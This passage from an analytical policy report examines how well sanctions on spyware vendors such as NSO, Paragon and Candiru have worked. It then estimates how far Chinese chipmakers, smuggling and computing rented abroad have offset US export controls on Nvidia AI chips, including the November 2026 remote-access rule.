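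The method also makes it hard to detect a shrinking market. If the researchers found no sign that a company was active in 2024, but no sign that it had closed either, they recorded it as active. A vendor that stopped trading without formally dissolving would stay in the count. The count also misses some companies, because company registers in Israel and India, two of the three countries where the industry is concentrated, publish little. Graham and colleagues call their data a sample and a snapshot, and it is safer to use it to see who is connected to whom than to measure the blacklist's effect.

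The rise in American investors is more informative, because all 31 reportedly put money into spyware companies in 2024. Israel had 26 investors and Italy had 12, according to The Record's *US investors in spyware firms nearly tripled in 2024*. But in these totals, a fund that buys a whole vendor counts the same as one that takes a small stake.

None of these figures measures the number of victims. In 2019 one vendor's customers attacked about 1,400 WhatsApp users in roughly two weeks, while many firms in the dataset may never have sold a working attack. If NSO had closed and three tiny vendors had opened, the number of vendors would have risen by two, but the number of hacked phones would probably have fallen. The number of vendors could equally fall while the number of hacked phones rises, if one vendor takes over the customers of several others.

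Counting victims directly is hard because spyware is hard to detect. Most known cases are found because Apple or WhatsApp warns the target, or because a laboratory examines the phone. Citizen Lab's *Exposing AdFection*, from October 2026, gave the first public confirmation that a vendor's customers could infect phones through targeted advertisements without a click. The attackers had used Candiru's spyware on devices at the broadcaster Al Jazeera. Earlier victim counts could have missed people attacked in this way. Serbia's 14 known targets are also a minimum, since they are only the people investigators identified.

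The data also leave out spyware that governments write themselves. The Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts and Where to Find Them* (2024) acknowledges that buying spyware on the market is not the root cause of abuse. A government that wants to hack its critics will still want to after losing its vendor, and a capable one can build its own tool.

### Washington softens its position

The American measures had begun to loosen by 2025, partly because ownership changed and partly because the Trump administration took a different view. According to LAist's *What we know about how the U.S. government uses spyware*, an NPR report from May 2026, the immigration agency ICE signed a $2 million contract with Paragon in 2024. The Biden administration paused it almost immediately to check whether it complied with the 2023 order, and the Trump administration revived it in August 2025.

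By then AE Industrial Partners, an American private equity firm, had bought Paragon and merged it with REDLattice, an American cybersecurity company. Cooper Quintin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that the sale let ICE get around the order, which restricts spyware under foreign control. On this reading, the restriction changed the supplier's owner but not its product. American ownership partly addresses the security concern, because it reduces the risk of a foreign owner collecting secrets, but it doesn't help an Italian journalist whose phone a Paragon customer has hacked.

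The contract closed in January 2026, but the agency apparently kept using spyware. In April its acting director confirmed that he had approved spyware for Homeland Security Investigations, the branch that pursues serious crime, and maintained that its use complied with the order. He did not name the product. The Department of Homeland Security said it had no new contract with Paragon, but the agency could still have bought the spyware through REDLattice or another company. By July a senator was asking ICE to explain its purchase, according to CBS News' *Sen. Gary Peters wants ICE to explain why it bought spyware*.

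Candiru also found an American buyer, Integrity Partners, which invested in it in early 2025 while it was still on the Entity List. Graham and colleagues call this a critical enforcement gap. The list does not by itself stop Americans from owning a listed firm, so the purchase was consistent with the rule but undercut the policy behind it. Financial sanctions like those on Intellexa would have prohibited the purchase.

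NSO spent at least $7.6 million on American lobbying between 2020 and 2024, much of it aimed at getting off the list, according to Tech Policy Press. In May 2025 US officials said the administration would neither seek NSO's removal nor rescind the 2023 order. That autumn the company announced that American investors had acquired it. Robert Simonds, a Hollywood producer, led the group, and David Friedman, President Trump's former ambassador to Israel, became chairman, according to Kabri's *Former US ambassador to Israel named chair of spyware firm NSO Group*. Friedman called the listing political and promised to work to get NSO off the list, according to Kahana's *Ex-US ambassador targets Biden blacklist in first day as NSO president* (2025). In May 2026 NSO was still on the list, and NPR could not establish the status of the sale.

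In December 2025 the Treasury lifted its sanctions on three people it had linked to Intellexa. Insurance Journal's *US Lifts Sanctions on Trio Accused of Work on ‘Predator’ Spyware* (2026) calls this a partial reversal of the first American sanctions over the misuse of phone-hacking software. An official told Reuters that the three had taken steps to separate themselves from Intellexa. Two months later, a Greek court convicted one of them in connection with Predator abuses in Greece. The sanctions on Intellexa's founder, Tal Dilian, stayed in place.

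Paragon has gained the most from the new climate. *Controversial spyware firm Paragon to go public by end of year* (Smalley, 2026) reports that REDLattice plans to list on Nasdaq around the end of 2026. The combined business had revenue of $267 million in the year to June, up 29% from the year before, but that includes REDLattice's other work as well as Graphite. Going public would require the company to disclose more, which may help its critics. *Beware of spyware* (Khan and Oribhabor, 2026) describes how the campaign group Access Now wrote to four pension funds in September about their investments in AE Industrial Partners.

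In December 2026, Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, alleged that NSO had full access to what the previous government collected with Pegasus, including his own communications. NSO has long denied having such access and did not respond to the new allegation. Polish prosecutors have charged nine people over the use of the spyware. They are pursuing the officials who bought and used it, who are not covered by vendor blacklists.

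### Limits on sellers, limits on buyers and the Pall Mall talks

Blacklisting a firm is quick and can scare off lenders and customers as well as suppliers. NSO's experience suggests that this can hurt a vendor with large debts. But the effect depends on governments keeping up with changing names, owners and middlemen, and new vendors aren't on the blacklist when they start.

A rule for buyers avoids some of these difficulties. Since the 2023 order describes unacceptable products instead of naming companies, an agency cannot comply just by choosing a vendor that nobody has blacklisted yet. Because the United States is such a large customer, the order also gives vendors a reason to behave well, as Paragon's efforts to please Washington suggest. But the order binds only federal agencies, each agency judges for itself whether a product complies, and the public can rarely check those judgments.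 A later president can also cancel the order.

Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to get many governments, companies and campaign groups to agree on rules for the whole trade. In April 2025 it produced a voluntary code of practice for states, which about two dozen governments have endorsed. The code covers how states regulate vendors and how they use such tools themselves. Unlike the American order, it also explicitly covers resellers, brokers and other intermediaries, although Roberts and colleagues think it gives too little attention to how they work. A code for companies is now under discussion.

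International rules could in principle close the routes that a single country leaves open, as Israel's cut in export destinations did for Israeli vendors. But a voluntary code has no penalty for governments that ignore it, and the states most likely to hack their critics have the least reason to sign. Signing may also change little. Japan signed an earlier joint statement against the misuse of spyware, yet in 2024 the Japanese firm Sompo Cyber Security entered a new partnership with Cognyte, an Israeli surveillance vendor.

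Britain's National Cyber Security Centre estimated in 2023 that at least 80 countries had bought commercial hacking tools over the previous decade. In 2026 it estimated that about 100 have access to spyware and similar tools. The estimates measure slightly different things, so comparing them may overstate or understate the growth. Both are several times the number of governments that have endorsed the code.

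## AI chips: Chinese replacements for Nvidia

Making advanced AI chips requires factories that take years to build, whereas a few skilled people can start a spyware company. So when the United States restricted sales of Nvidia's chips to China, buyers had some substitutes, but not enough. Chinese companies now make about half of the AI chips sold in China. They have replaced a smaller share of the computing power, and part of their growth comes from Chinese government policy rather than the US restrictions.

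Computers train an AI model by repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers to improve its output. An ordinary processor does a few calculations at a time, while an AI chip, or accelerator, does thousands. Developers of frontier models link tens of thousands of accelerators for a single training run. The computing power used in such runs has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018, according to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Training requires chips that calculate fast and move data in and out of memory fast, while running a finished model for users, known as inference, often depends more on memory.

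### What Washington allowed, 2022 to 2026

In October 2022 the United States banned exports to China of chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, a 2020 model. The ban depended on a chip's calculating speed and the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia slowed the links and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as the originals. In October 2023 the US government banned those too and set much stricter limits on calculating speed. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15% of the H200's calculating speed but unusually fast memory, so it suits inference. The US government stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again later that year, but Beijing then refused the chips.

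ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates how many Nvidia chips China bought legally under each rule. It converts the chips into H100-equivalents (one equals the computing power of one Nvidia H100) based only on calculating speed.

| Period | Best Nvidia chips on legal sale | Chips sold | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 to October 2022 | A100 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| October 2022 to October 2023 | A800, H800 | 237,000 | 155,000 |
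| October 2023 to April 2025 | H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |

Chinese buyers received over six times as many chips in the third period as in the second, but the chips' combined calculating speed was less than 50% higher. The H20s were more useful for inference than the last column suggests.

On 8 December 2025 the Trump administration announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. A rule published in January 2026 replaced the presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review. The government also took a 25% share by routing the chips, which are made in Taiwan, through the United States and charging a 25% tariff before they went on to China.

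Few of the licensed chips arrived. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that companies asked to ship 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips between December and May, and that the Commerce Department approved 879,000. Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026) reports that a department official told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached China and Hong Kong. Sales then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped these shipments, without giving a reason.

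### Who sells AI chips in China

The market research firm IDC counts accelerators shipped in China. The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market* gives IDC's figures for 2025, and TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) gives them for the first half of 2026.

| Maker | 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
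| All makers | about 4 million | about 2 million |
| Nvidia | 2.2 million (55%) | 678,000 (34%) |
| Huawei | 812,000 (20%) | 572,000 (28%) |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 265,000 (7%) | 7% |
| Cambricon | 116,000 (3%) | 5% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 116,000 (3%) | 4% |

Chinese makers together shipped 1.65 million cards in 2025, or 41% of the market. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion to about $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. By July, Chinese chips had passed half of the market, but Nvidia still led in training frontier models (Li 2026, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*).

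Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, described the company's Chinese share in 2026 as having "dropped to zero", while IDC put it at 34%. The two may be counting different things. Nvidia had hardly delivered any H200s by July, so the 678,000 cards must mostly be something else, which could be older stock, weaker models or smuggled chips. IDC did not specify which products it counted, or whether they include the banned B200 and B300, according to *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网).

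### Market share and replacement

Market share shows how sales were split among sellers, not how many chips buyers would have had without the restriction. If Nvidia and Huawei were the only sellers and Nvidia's sales fell to zero, Huawei would have 100% of the market even if it sold one chip. Market share also counts every card equally, regardless of performance.

Between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, Nvidia's shipments in China fell 44%, by about 530,000 cards, while Huawei's rose by at most 270,000. Huawei therefore replaced at most about half of the lost cards. But if those were mostly H20s, which have only 15% of an H100's calculating speed, the loss was equivalent to about 80,000 H100s. McGuire reports that researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, found that Huawei's Ascend 910C does about 60% of an H100's work. At that rating, Huawei added the equivalent of at most about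 160,000 H100s, or 200% of the loss.

That figure fits the H20 ban of 2025 reasonably well. Huawei's Ascend 950 and Cambricon's newest chip produce output 50% to 150% faster than the H20 when running models, according to Morgan Stanley data in The Next Web's *US export controls are pushing China's AI chip industry away from GPUs*. A Chinese buyer who lost access to the H20 can now get a faster chip, if enough are available.

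The earlier bans took away much more, and measuring replacement against them requires guessing what China would have bought without them. Nvidia sold about 4.5 million chips worldwide in 2025. If four-fifths were from its Blackwell generation, worth 2.5 H100s each, and the rest were worth one H100 each, the total is about 9.9 million H100-equivalents. China provided 20–25% of Nvidia's revenue before the controls, but its share would probably have shrunk even without them, because American companies have since increased their spending so much. The table below therefore uses three possible shares. It subtracts 0.3 million H100-equivalents for the Nvidia cards that did reach China, treating them all as H20s.

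If each Huawei card counts as 60% of an H100, the 812,000 Huawei sold equal about 487,000 H100s. Other Chinese makers sold 838,000 cards, and ChinaTalk estimates that each of their chips is equivalent to between 13% and 26% of an H100. At 17%, they add about 142,000, bringing the total to about 630,000 H100-equivalents.

The research group Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. It expects Nvidia's chips made that year to equal 23 million H100s. Other Chinese makers would bring the Chinese total to the equivalent of about 1 million H100s if they kept up their pace from the first half of the year.

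| Share of Nvidia's output China would have bought | Replaced by Chinese makers, 2025 | Replaced by Chinese makers, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 50% |
| 15% | 53% | 32% |
| 20% | 37% | 23% |

The level depends so heavily on the first column that no single figure is very reliable. The fall from 2025 to 2026 is more reliable because it appears in every row. Huawei is nearly doubling its output, but Nvidia is more than doubling its output of computing power, so the amount China forgoes grows faster than the amount Chinese makers add.

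Several of the assumptions overstate how far Chinese chips replaced Nvidia's. The estimate assumes the Chinese makers would have sold nothing without the American rules, although Beijing was likely to favour them anyway. It treats all of Huawei's 2025 cards as 910Cs, but some were older 910Bs, which calculate about a third as fast as an H100. The 60% figure is a single ratio applied to every kind of work, and McGuire names the comparison chip as the H100 in one place and the H200 in another. Epoch's 2026 figures use specifications on paper, and it thinks Huawei's less mature software lowers the performance users get.

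If many of the Nvidia cards in IDC's count were smuggled top models, Nvidia's sales fell by less than the table assumes, and the true rates are higher. The table leaves out smuggled chips and computing rented abroad, which also made up some of the loss.

### Full factories and scarce memory

Huawei's customers want more chips than it can deliver. SMIC, China's main chipmaker, manufactures Huawei's chips and is running at 98% of capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest ones, according to an investment analyst quoted in *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026). Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that Huawei's Ascend chips take about eight months to go from blank wafer to finished processor, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's. SMIC also gets fewer working chips from each wafer, largely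 because limits on chipmaking equipment keep it on older methods.

Memory is the tighter limit in Epoch's analysis. Leading accelerators use high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor, and China makes little of it. Epoch breaks down Huawei's expected 1.5 million chips for 2026 by where their memory comes from:

| Memory source | Chips |
|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese-made | 750,000 |
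| Foreign memory stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Newly smuggled foreign memory | 80,000 |

A third of the chips therefore depend on foreign memory, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out this year. Huawei's most plentiful new chip, the Ascend 950PR, uses slower memory, so Huawei aims it at the part of inference that moves the least data. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

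SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* also concludes that processors are not the main problem. It calculates that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend processor dies (the bare pieces of silicon) each year if it devoted all its advanced lines to them. But SMIC has other customers, and the dies need memory to become usable accelerators.

Some Chinese substitutes also rely on foreign parts. A teardown of the 910C, Huawei's leading chip in 2025, found processor dies from Taiwan's TSMC and memory from the South Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix. According to McGuire, TSMC made nearly three million such dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024 despite American rules. Much of the apparent Chinese replacement of Nvidia in 2025 was therefore Taiwanese and Korean production rerouted through Huawei, and buyers can't keep relying on it once the stock runs out.

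IDC's totals also suggest that buyers went without. About 2 million cards shipped in the first half of 2026, the same pace as in 2025, while Nvidia's worldwide output was rising steeply. Chinese companies probably would not have asked for 3.4 million American chips in six months if domestic ones had met their needs, although sellers may inflate such requests when they expect refusals.

### Beijing's part in the switch

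American rules were an obvious cause of Nvidia's decline in China until late 2025, but since then Beijing has been holding back chips that Washington had approved. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in early November despite demand from Chinese technology firms. Each H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so the stockpile has roughly two-thirds of the computing power of all the chips Huawei will make this year. The count comes from two unnamed people. If Nvidia's $2.4 billion of sales in the latest quarter covered the whole stockpile, each chip would have sold for only $4,000, so either Nvidia had not yet booked most of the chips as sold or the count is too high.

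Beijing began allowing some H200 imports in August, case by case. In *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, James (2026) reports that each company had to keep most of its American-licensed allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland. Several large internet companies received about 10,000 each. For a while, the two governments' conditions conflicted. According to Tom's Hardware, American regulators required Chinese buyers to use the H200 only inside China, while Beijing told them to use Nvidia hardware only in their operations abroad.

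If Beijing would have steered buyers to Huawei anyway, those Huawei sales do not count towards the replacement rate, and the Nvidia sales that Beijing blocked do not count as a loss caused by American rules. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, expects Beijing to keep up demand for domestic chips whatever Washington does, through purchasing mandates and limits on foreign chips in critical infrastructure. But American export restrictions give Beijing a strong reason for that policy. A company that has lost access to the A100, then the H800, then the H20 has learned not to build its data centres around the next permitted chip, and officials can draw the same lesson for the country. Nobody has measured how much of Beijing's policy is a response to American restrictions.

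McGuire reads Beijing's refusal of the H20 as a negotiating tactic to obtain better chips. Its continued refusal to admit the better H200 in bulk counts against that reading, though Beijing may have been holding out for Blackwell chips.

### Did the controls build a rival?

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang argues that export controls handed the Chinese market to Nvidia's competitors. He told the Associated Press that Nvidia had about 95% of that market before the controls (quoted in *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China*, 2026), and he now calls its Chinese rivals "giants". Huawei's rising revenue supports his argument, as does IDC's data, in which nine of eleven Chinese suppliers increased their shipments.

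His best evidence is about software. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, which makes other chips hard to adopt. DeepSeek spent months rewriting its code for Huawei's equivalent, CANN. In April 2026 it released its V4 model, tuned for Huawei's Ascend chips, after giving Huawei early access that it did not offer Nvidia. Alibaba and Tencent were running V4 on their clouds within hours. Once developers have switched, they have less reason to return to Nvidia even if its chips become available, and each new user makes CANN more worthwhile for the next.

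McGuire, a former American official, argues that Huawei cannot catch up with Nvidia. He compares the companies' published plans and finds that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's in late 2025 and will be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. Huawei cannot make up the difference in quantity, because even on assumptions meant to favour it, he projects that its total output of computing power will fall from about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027. Three million of Nvidia's H200s in 2026 would have given China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Epoch, working separately with later data, reaches nearly the same result and expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030.

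McGuire's record on quantities is mixed. He treated 800,000 Huawei chips in 2025 as an extreme case, twice the highest public estimate, and IDC later counted 812,000. His conclusion still held because he had also calculated the result for 800,000 chips. The comparison with Nvidia's worldwide output also overstates what Chinese buyers need, since Huawei only has to supply China. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese-made chips provide about 900,000 of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that Chinese firms can use, or about a third rather than 4%.

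Huang has an obvious interest in selling chips, and his claim is also weak because Huawei already had an Ascend chip before the 2022 controls. TSMC made that chip until Washington cut off the supply in 2020. The 2022 controls therefore did not create the rival, and at most brought it customers, money and practice sooner. Even that effect is doubtful at present, because a company whose factory is full and whose customers wait a year would sell about as many chips with Nvidia in the market. IFP accordingly expects American sales to add to China's computing power without displacing Chinese production.

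Nvidia's absence could still help Huawei by letting it charge more, and the price of the 950PR has reportedly risen about 20%. The absence will matter more if Huawei's supply grows. SMIC aims to increase its most advanced capacity fivefold over two years, and whether it can depends largely on the limits on chipmaking machines and memory. If those limits fail while the chip ban stays in place, Huawei will have both the capacity and a protected market, and Huang's argument will look much stronger than it does now.

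## AI chips: smuggling and computing rented abroad

Chinese companies that cannot get enough chips from Huawei have also kept using Nvidia's. Some buy chips smuggled into China in breach of American law. Others rent computing power over the internet from foreign data centres, which was generally legal until November 2026. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggling and renting together probably supply almost half of China's AI computing power.

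### Who owns the chip and who uses it

Before November the American rules depended on where a chip went and who owned it, not on who used it. Exporters needed a licence to supply advanced AI chips to a company headquartered in China, even for a data centre in another country, as BIS (2026) repeated in May. A Malaysian company could buy the same chips without a licence and rent them to a customer in Shenzhen. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), such rentals were legal even if the data centre was in the United States. It also found that at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities had sought restricted technology through cloud services in third countries. The Biden administration took limited steps against such rentals in its last weeks, but the Trump administration suspended them before they took effect. A 2024 bill on remote access passed the House of Representatives but stalled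 in the Senate.

Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company with close ties to China, may have used both routes. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025, and rented computing power to Alibaba and other Chinese firms from data centres in South-East Asia. Grunewald writes that Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request and could not find about 50,000 of the chips. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. An exporter can't easily tell the two routes apart, because both begin with a legal sale to a foreign company.

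Chinese users who rent chips abroad can get the latest models in large working clusters, but a foreign government can cut off the service. Smuggled chips can cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, but nobody can switch them off from abroad.

### Estimates built from known cases

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) contains the most detailed public estimate of chip smuggling, which it reached in two ways. For the first, Epoch counted the chips that indictments and press investigations described as diverted or missing in 2024 and 2025, about 157,000 chips with the computing power of 282,000 Nvidia H100s. Epoch discounted this total for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then scaled it up to 530,000 H100-equivalents by assuming that investigators detect about a quarter of all smuggling.

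The other calculation starts inside China, where selling these chips is legal and traders advertise them. Epoch multiplied the number of traders by the volume each probably handled, then added an allowance for companies that arrange their own imports, which gave 700,000 H100-equivalents. Combining the two calculations produced a central estimate of 660,000 by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

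Two cases account for about nine-tenths of the known diversion. In one, American prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Super Micro diverted $2.5 billion of servers. The other is Megaspeed's missing chips, without which the known total falls from 282,000 to about 171,000. Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China. The detection rate is even more uncertain, because Epoch based it partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud and considers anything from 10% to 80% possible.

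Two earlier estimates are lower, though well within Epoch's range. CNAS (2025) put smuggling in 2024 at about 140,000 chips, and ChinaTalk extended that work to 2025. The table gives all three estimates in H100-equivalents, using Epoch's conversions.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | – | 312,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 |

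The agreement among these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch modelled its count of Chinese traders on the CNAS method. All the estimates also rely on much the same journalism.

By Epoch's figures, the number of smuggled chips rose by two-thirds from 2024 to 2025, while their computing power tripled because smugglers had moved to Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation.

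### Trade records and the 1.5 gigawatt claim

Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, give a much higher figure. They write in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips, measured by the electricity they need, ended up in China. The firm tracks chips through the supply chain and finds far more leaving the factories than it can locate in data centres outside China. Much of its data is private, but the article supports the claim with public trade records.

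Taiwan records the country to which it ships a server, while China records the country that made it. When a Taiwanese server is shipped to China through Malaysia, Taiwan therefore counts it as an export to Malaysia, and China counts it as an import from Taiwan. The value of the servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value Taiwan reports exporting to China.

The mismatch is evidence of trade through third countries, but that trade may be legal. The customs code also covers ordinary servers, which need no licence. Licensed H200s must account for some of the 2026 gap, since they go from Taiwan to China through the United States. Grunewald estimates, though, that only about 40,000 had entered the mainland by November.

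Nanos and colleagues use prices to answer the objection about ordinary servers. Dividing value by units for the Malaysian and Indonesian trade gives $350,000 to $450,000 per server, a price only AI servers reach. This is good evidence that AI servers make up most of the value, but it doesn't show which chips they contain. The firm counts at least $11 billion of such trade in 2026. At roughly $31,000 a chip, the average in the Super Micro case, this would be about 350,000 chips.

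*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, by Juniewicz for Epoch, compares the two countries' trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smugglers have much more reason to mislead Malaysian customs than Chinese customs. The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 100,000 chips, roughly a fifth of the number Epoch thinks were smuggled in those years.

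The number of chips that 1.5 gigawatts can power depends on how much power each chip needs. Grunewald estimates that the $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers need just over 100 megawatts, and Epoch counts about 80,000 chips in them. That is about 1.25 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the rest of the server. At that rate, 1.5 gigawatts would power 1.2 million chips, equivalent to about 2.1 million H100s if the mix of models was the same as in those servers. Newer chips draw more power. At 2 kilowatts each, 1.5 gigawatts would power only 750,000 chips, but these would still equal about 1.9 million H100s if all were Blackwells.

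Either way, SemiAnalysis's total is about three times Epoch's central estimate and above the top of Epoch's range. Epoch's estimate stops at the end of 2025, so both could be right if smugglers moved about 1.35 million H100-equivalents in the first eleven months of 2026, nearly three times as many as in all of 2025. The $11 billion in public records would cover perhaps half to two-thirds of that amount. The rest depends on private data that outsiders cannot check, from a firm that sells subscriptions to it.

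Nvidia long denied that there was a smuggling problem. Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China* quotes Nvidia telling the Financial Times in 2025 that it had "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". The company also dismissed as far-fetched a report that DeepSeek had used smuggled chips. American prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro in March 2026. In November, according to a Korean press report that Nanos and colleagues cite, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four South-East Asian countries. Nvidia may only have been cautious, but it probably would not have given up those sales if it thought diversion was negligible.

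Customs officers stop little of the trade. Malaysia has required permits for shipments of American AI chips since 2025, and Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports one seizure, worth about a thousandth of the $11 billion.

### What smuggling adds to the replacement rate

Chinese chipmakers replaced an estimated 37% to 91% of the Nvidia computing power that China lost in 2025, depending on how much China would have bought without the controls. These percentages are considerably higher if Epoch's estimates of that year's smuggling are included.

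| Share of Nvidia's output China would have bought | Chinese makers only | With smuggled chips, central estimate | With smuggled chips, low to high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 161% | 119–278% |
| 15% | 53% | 94% | 69–162% |
| 20% | 37% | 66% | 49–114% |

A rate far above 100% would mean that the controls left Chinese buyers with much more computing power than they would have had in an open market. That is hard to believe, so probably either the 10% share is too low or the smuggling estimate is too high. On the middle assumption, smuggling nearly closed the gap in 2025, although buyers paid more for their chips.

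The same assumption gives Chinese makers 32% for 2026. If SemiAnalysis is right about the scale of smuggling, smuggled chips would add about 40 points, but a sizeable gap would remain because Nvidia's output has grown so fast. None of these figures includes rented computing.

### Renting from abroad

An analyst at Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, estimates that Chinese firms get about 30% of their AI computing power from data centres abroad (quoted by Kok and colleagues). The Institute for Progress projected in October that this overseas computing power would grow from about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. That increase of 1.8 million is nearly twice what all Chinese chipmakers are likely to produce in 2026.

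The institute also expected rented computing to make up about a third of China's total by the end of 2027, according to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026). For both shares to be right, the computing power inside China would have to grow almost two and a half times in a year, from about 2.3 million H100-equivalents to 5.6 million. Chinese factories could not come close to supplying that growth alone, so without large imports or extensive smuggling, the rented share would have been well above a third.

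### The November 2026 rule

BIS filed a rule on 16 November 2026 to close the rental route, and it took effect on 19 November. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires anyone who exports advanced AI chips, or passes them on abroad, to get a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or their foreign subsidiaries. The rule treats Macau and other countries under American arms embargoes the same way. BIS will judge applications case by case.

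According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of calculating speed weighted by the precision of the calculations. An H100 scores 15,832, so the limit is about 760 H100s or 300 Blackwells. Data centres that share their work over a network count as one. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of linked chips, far over the limit, but a small firm running a finished model may stay under it. To rent a million H100-equivalents in blocks under the limit, Chinese firms would need more than 1,300 separate data centres.

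A data centre that has bought its chips needs a licence when it later takes on large Chinese customers. Centres that already had such customers must get one within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". The requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as the software that picks videos for a social media user.

The rule also requires a licence for any advanced AI chip going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American parents are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. The licence requirement is as relevant to smuggling as to renting, because it makes the legal first sale harder.

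Chinese customers still seem able to use data centres inside the United States, because a chip that stays in the country is not an export. Nanos and colleagues noted in December, after the rule took effect, that Chinese companies may legally build data centres there and use them from abroad.

### The first effects

Suppliers and lenders reacted within days. An analyst told Kok and colleagues that at least two of Nvidia's server partners had suspended deliveries to customers in South-East Asia. Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Some operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

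Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors on 18 November that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and could lengthen development of a future version of the company's Hunyuan model. Alibaba's chief executive said a day later that the company might scale back its long-term plans for data centres. Both warnings are forecasts, and both companies benefit from having an outside explanation if their models fall behind. The paused loan and the suspended deliveries are better evidence that the rule is having an effect, because they cost the parties money.

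Nvidia tightened its own controls in the same weeks, so the change can't all be attributed to the rule. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned over a relationship with a Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspect of spying for China. On 17 November, the day Nvidia announced the halt to its H200 shipments, it set up a board committee on national security and export controls. Huang returned on 23 November, but a consultant told Kok and colleagues he still expected Nvidia to "double down on compliance". A server maker that cancelled a delivery to Malaysia that month could have been responding to the law, to Nvidia or to the scandal.

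### Closing a route when home factories are full

A company that loses its rented chips cannot simply order from Huawei, which already has more orders than it can fill. Any chip Huawei sells to that company leaves another Chinese customer without one, so the shortage will mostly change who gets domestic chips. An analyst quoted by Kok and colleagues expects Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba to cope best, while start-ups such as Moonshot AI and MiniMax may have to rent from their rivals.

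For the next year or so, domestic production should replace almost none of the rented computing that the rule removes. Chinese output will grow, but it would have grown without the rule. Two other sources could respond faster.

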